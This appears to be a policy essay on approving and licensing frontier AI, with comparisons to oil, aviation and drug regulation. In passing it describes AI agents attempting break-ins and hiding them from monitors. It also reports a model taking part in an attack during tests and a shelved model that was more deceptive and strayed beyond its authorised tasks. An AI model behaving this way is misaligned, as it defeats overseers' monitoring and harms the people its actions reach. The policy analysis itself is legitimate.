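Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. In a safety case, the operator must identify the major hazards and explain how it controls them, and the regulator must accept the case before work starts. The regulator does not have to specify every technical detail, which suits an industry where the operator knows the equipment best.

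*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make that a system is safe. The first is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, and the second is that outside controls would prevent one. If neither is true, the developer can argue that the system would behave well even though it could do harm. The fourth argument, for very advanced systems, relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust.

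The developer of the agent from the first section might claim in a safety case that the agent will cause less than one serious break-in a year. Suppose the agent carries out 365 million tasks a year and attempts a break-in once in 100 million tasks, and that a monitor stops 90% of attempts. The agent would then make 3.65 attempts a year, of which about 0.4 would succeed, so the claim would hold. But the developer would need about 300 million tests with no attempted break-in to establish the attempt rate by testing alone. The 90% figure is also doubtful, because an agent capable of a break-in may be good at hiding one. If the monitor stopped only half the attempts, about 1.8 a year would succeed and the claim would fail.

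A written safety case lets an official see which number to challenge, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the document was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI authority should probably pay a separate team to write the case that a system is dangerous, and read it alongside the safety case.

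### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these two laws and the Illinois law, which adds outside audits, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same |
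| Before release | Published safety framework; report on each new model | The same, plus registration with the state |
| Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban as part of the RAISE Act in 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the stricter state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

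A published framework may do little to bind the company that wrote it, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting the safeguards the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said the model could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies.

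OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and chose the test that decided whether it applied, though it may well have been right about the risk. California could act only after the release, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the state published recommendations in November for baseline standards that it would set itself, but these are not yet law.

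### China's filing before launch

China has required something close to approval since August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company sends its test results and question sets to the provincial office, which runs its own checks, and cannot launch the service until it receives a filing number. In-house and research use are exempt.

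A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, specifies the tests.

| What the company tests | Minimum quantity | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 random items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
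| Questions it should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The requirement in the last row is a good idea that other countries could copy, because it stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. The system can also handle large numbers of services. The authorities had registered 346 by March 2025.

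However, the standard mostly tests what a chatbot says and doesn't measure what an agent does with its tools. Its list of 31 risks starts with content that threatens the political order, and also includes discrimination and breaches of privacy. A pass mark of 90% allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which would be far too many if the questions were about making a biological weapon. China's experience shows that a government can run numerical tests on a large scale before launch, but offers little evidence that they prevent catastrophes. It also shows that a government can use product approval to control what chatbots say.

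### Unwritten permission in Washington

The United States has no licensing law for AI, but in the summer of 2026 some companies needed something like permission. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to submit advanced models for government review before release. Lawfare reports that the review period was cut from 90 days in a draft to 30 after objections that the review would slow American companies. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the order expressly states that it creates no mandatory licensing or clearance requirement.

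On 12 June the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. The Next Web (2026) cites an AI executive who called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime", although EU law does not require a licence for a model. Sol later took part in the July attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. The partner list restricted only access outside the company, so it did not limit OpenAI's internal use of Sol.

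CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished the rules for the voluntary reviews in August but had not released them a month later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered. When the rules are unpublished, a developer doesn't know what it has to prove, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors alike.

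Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed mandatory licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But export-control law already existed, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply with a request it could legally refuse. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends publishing the capabilities that trigger a review, the threshold for an emergency, the notice period and a way to appeal. These would be sensible minimum conditions for a compulsory system too.

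The administration has since made a separate, nonbinding accord with the leading laboratories. On 3 December its AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### Bills in Congress and a promise in Britain

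Several proposals in Congress would set binding rules. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency could not block the release or require the developer to fix the model, as the law firm King & Spalding points out.

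The bill's fines start at $100,000 a day. But a company that skipped the access period would owe nothing if it withdrew the model and handed it over within seven days. Withdrawing the model would not help much if thousands of people had already downloaded its weights.

In September Warner and Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day, the maximum daily penalty for one violation would be less than half a percent of daily revenue. By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

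*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals that go further. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What a developer needs before release | Who tests the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | An evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
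| MONITOR Act | Approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Compliance with government safety standards, before internal use as well | Government evaluators inside the company |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest, but note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately.

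None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a rival draft that would let Washington block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. Two days later, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations urged senators to make independent audits mandatory and let states add stricter rules.

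In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. The government repeated the commitment in that July's King's Speech but had not published a bill by the end of 2025. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes would create an AI authority, but such bills seldom pass without government support. AISI therefore still needs developers' consent to test models before release.

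### What drug approval achieved

Medicines are the best-studied example of approval before sale. A company must show in controlled trials that a drug is safe and effective for a stated use, and it needs the FDA's permission before testing it on people.

Delay has been the main complaint about FDA drug approval, and the fees that drugmakers have paid since 1992 did a lot to reduce it by letting the agency hire more reviewers. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (US General Accounting Office, 2002) reports that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Safety problems later led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. The difference is about one drug in 270, too small to establish that faster reviews were more dangerous.

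Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access saved up to 310,000 years of life, while the withdrawn drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. This is a strong argument for funding reviewers properly, but a weaker one for deadlines, because Carpenter and colleagues found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

Approval also misses many safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 (32%), the agency later found a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public alert. A trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, and an AI audit can miss rare failures in the same way. Someone therefore still has to monitor the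 product after sale.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Approval protects people only if the authority understands the product. The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes how approval failed for the 737 MAX, where the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push its nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA specialists had assessed the weaker version and did not learn of the change. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

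A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the aircraft crashed. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash, in Ethiopia, happened less than five months after the first.

Delegation is hard to avoid, because Boeing's engineers knew more about the aircraft than the FAA did, and AI developers likewise know more about their systems than regulators do. But a law can limit the damage by requiring the developer to report every change made to a safety-critical part after the authority has assessed it, and by protecting the staff who do the checking from their own managers. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would at least work for the government, though after a year in a laboratory's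 offices they might start to see problems as the laboratory does.

### Software that changes every week

Unlike a drug, an AI agent may change every week, so a 30-day review of each update would leave about four versions waiting at any time. Some of those updates would fix security flaws, and delaying those by a month would be dangerous.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) identifies several other ways in which drug approval fits AI poorly. The product is hard to define when one model can run inside thousands of applications. Experts disagree about which harms to test for, whereas a drug trial usually measures a known disease. The danger may also spread to people who never chose to use the product. The paper concludes that simply copying drug approval would be inappropriate for frontier AI.

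Regulators can still borrow parts of drug approval for AI. Human trials begin with a few volunteers, and a developer could give a new agent to 100 customers before offering it to a million. An approval could cover a range of future versions, as the FDA's change control plans for medical AI do. The developer could then release security fixes immediately and report them afterwards, but would need a new review before letting the agent spend money or after a large new training run. The authority would have to check some updates at random, since a developer could otherwise report a new ability as a security fix.

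Weekly updates matter less for downloadable weights, because the developer cannot recall or repair copies once people have downloaded them. Releasing weights is therefore more like selling a drug, and the case for requiring approval is stronger.

### The argument over licensing

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) make the best-known case for strong controls. They identify three difficulties: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly to people who would misuse them. They propose setting safety standards, requiring developers to register and report so that officials can see what is being built, and enforcing the standards. Enforcement could mean fines, or requiring a licence to release frontier models and perhaps even to train them. They also warn that licensing could favour established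 firms and that a badly designed system would be hard to correct.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by several of the same researchers, is more cautious about timing. It suggests that legislators begin with broad principles under close supervision and write specific rules as people learn which precautions work. This partly answers the complaint that there is no agreed test of whether an AI system is safe. Officials can already test whether an agent breaks out of a sandbox or helps with a known kind of attack, and refuse permission if it does. But passing those tests would not prove that the agent was safe, and officials should avoid granting certificates that suggest otherwise. A law that required proof of safety that no test can supply would in effect be a ban.

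Delay does more harm in AI than in most industries. If a model is on sale for six months before its successor replaces it, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of its commercial life. Users also go without the model's benefits during the review, such as finding software flaws before criminals do. Developers can shorten the wait by giving officials access during training. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that restrictions on American models could help Chinese competitors. That is a reason to keep reviews short and limit them to the most capable models, but it is a weaker reason when the danger, such as an escaped agent, would also harm the developer's own country.

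Requiring permission can also protect large firms from competition. A $1 million review is a small expense for a large developer but a fifth of yearly revenue for a company with sales of $5 million. A high compute threshold would exempt the smaller company, which could hardly afford to train a model above it. Keeping the rules secret also favours large firms, and is harder to justify. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had seen the unpublished White House rules while open-source developers were largely left out. Publishing the rules would remove that advantage at almost no cost.

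A regulator may also come to serve the industry, or the politicians in office. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. An official who can delay a release can favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Fixed terms of office, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. This objection should worry supporters of licensing most, because companies and politicians have more to gain from influencing a regulator that has more power over releases.

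In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) focus instead on what happens after release. They expect AI to be transformative but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A hospital with secure computers is safer from every AI model used for hacking, including foreign and stolen models that no licence covers.

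Building resilience takes time, though, and a waiting period before release can provide some. According to Lawfare, Executive Order 14409 was meant to give the government and trusted partners access to a model before the public, so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities. A few weeks of early access may therefore do more good against cyberattacks than refusing permission to release the model. It would do little against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days.

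These arguments support a short wait before release, with early access, for most frontier models, and mandatory approval for the few whose release would be both dangerous and irreversible. Licensing the company makes sense mainly where the danger arises during training, before there is a product to approve.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). No law had required OpenAI to run the tests or act on the results.

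The decision supports leaving some responsibility with developers. OpenAI gave up an imminent launch, and its engineers found the problem sooner than most outside inspectors could have. But a competitor with the same results might have released the model, and the public might never have learned about those results.

Regulators had few guaranteed ways of finding out about OpenAI's model. California's SB 53 requires a report on a new model only when the developer releases it, so a shelved model needs none. The law also requires regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, but these need not include every failed test. Under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI would have had to notify the Commission that the model had crossed the compute threshold, but only if the company intended to sell the model in the EU. Signatories of the Code of Practice do not have to give the AI Office a full safety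 report until release. Reviewers in the White House's voluntary scheme might have had access to the model by late September, but the scheme's rules are secret.

Even under an approval law, officials might not have learned about the model if OpenAI had dropped it before applying. The FDA usually learns about drugs that fail, because it has to permit the trials. The SAFE AI Act would have a similar effect, since its evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally.

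Legislators could get much of this information without a licence by requiring developers to report, in confidence and within perhaps 15 days, any frontier model they held back for safety reasons. The report would list the failed tests and say whether staff could still use the model. As with near-miss reports, there should be no penalty for what is reported, because a penalty would give companies a reason to call every cancellation a business decision. In this case, officials could also have used the report to compare the withheld model with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about seven weeks later, and to ask whether OpenAI had made the new model more honest or had only trained it to pass the tests its predecessor failed.
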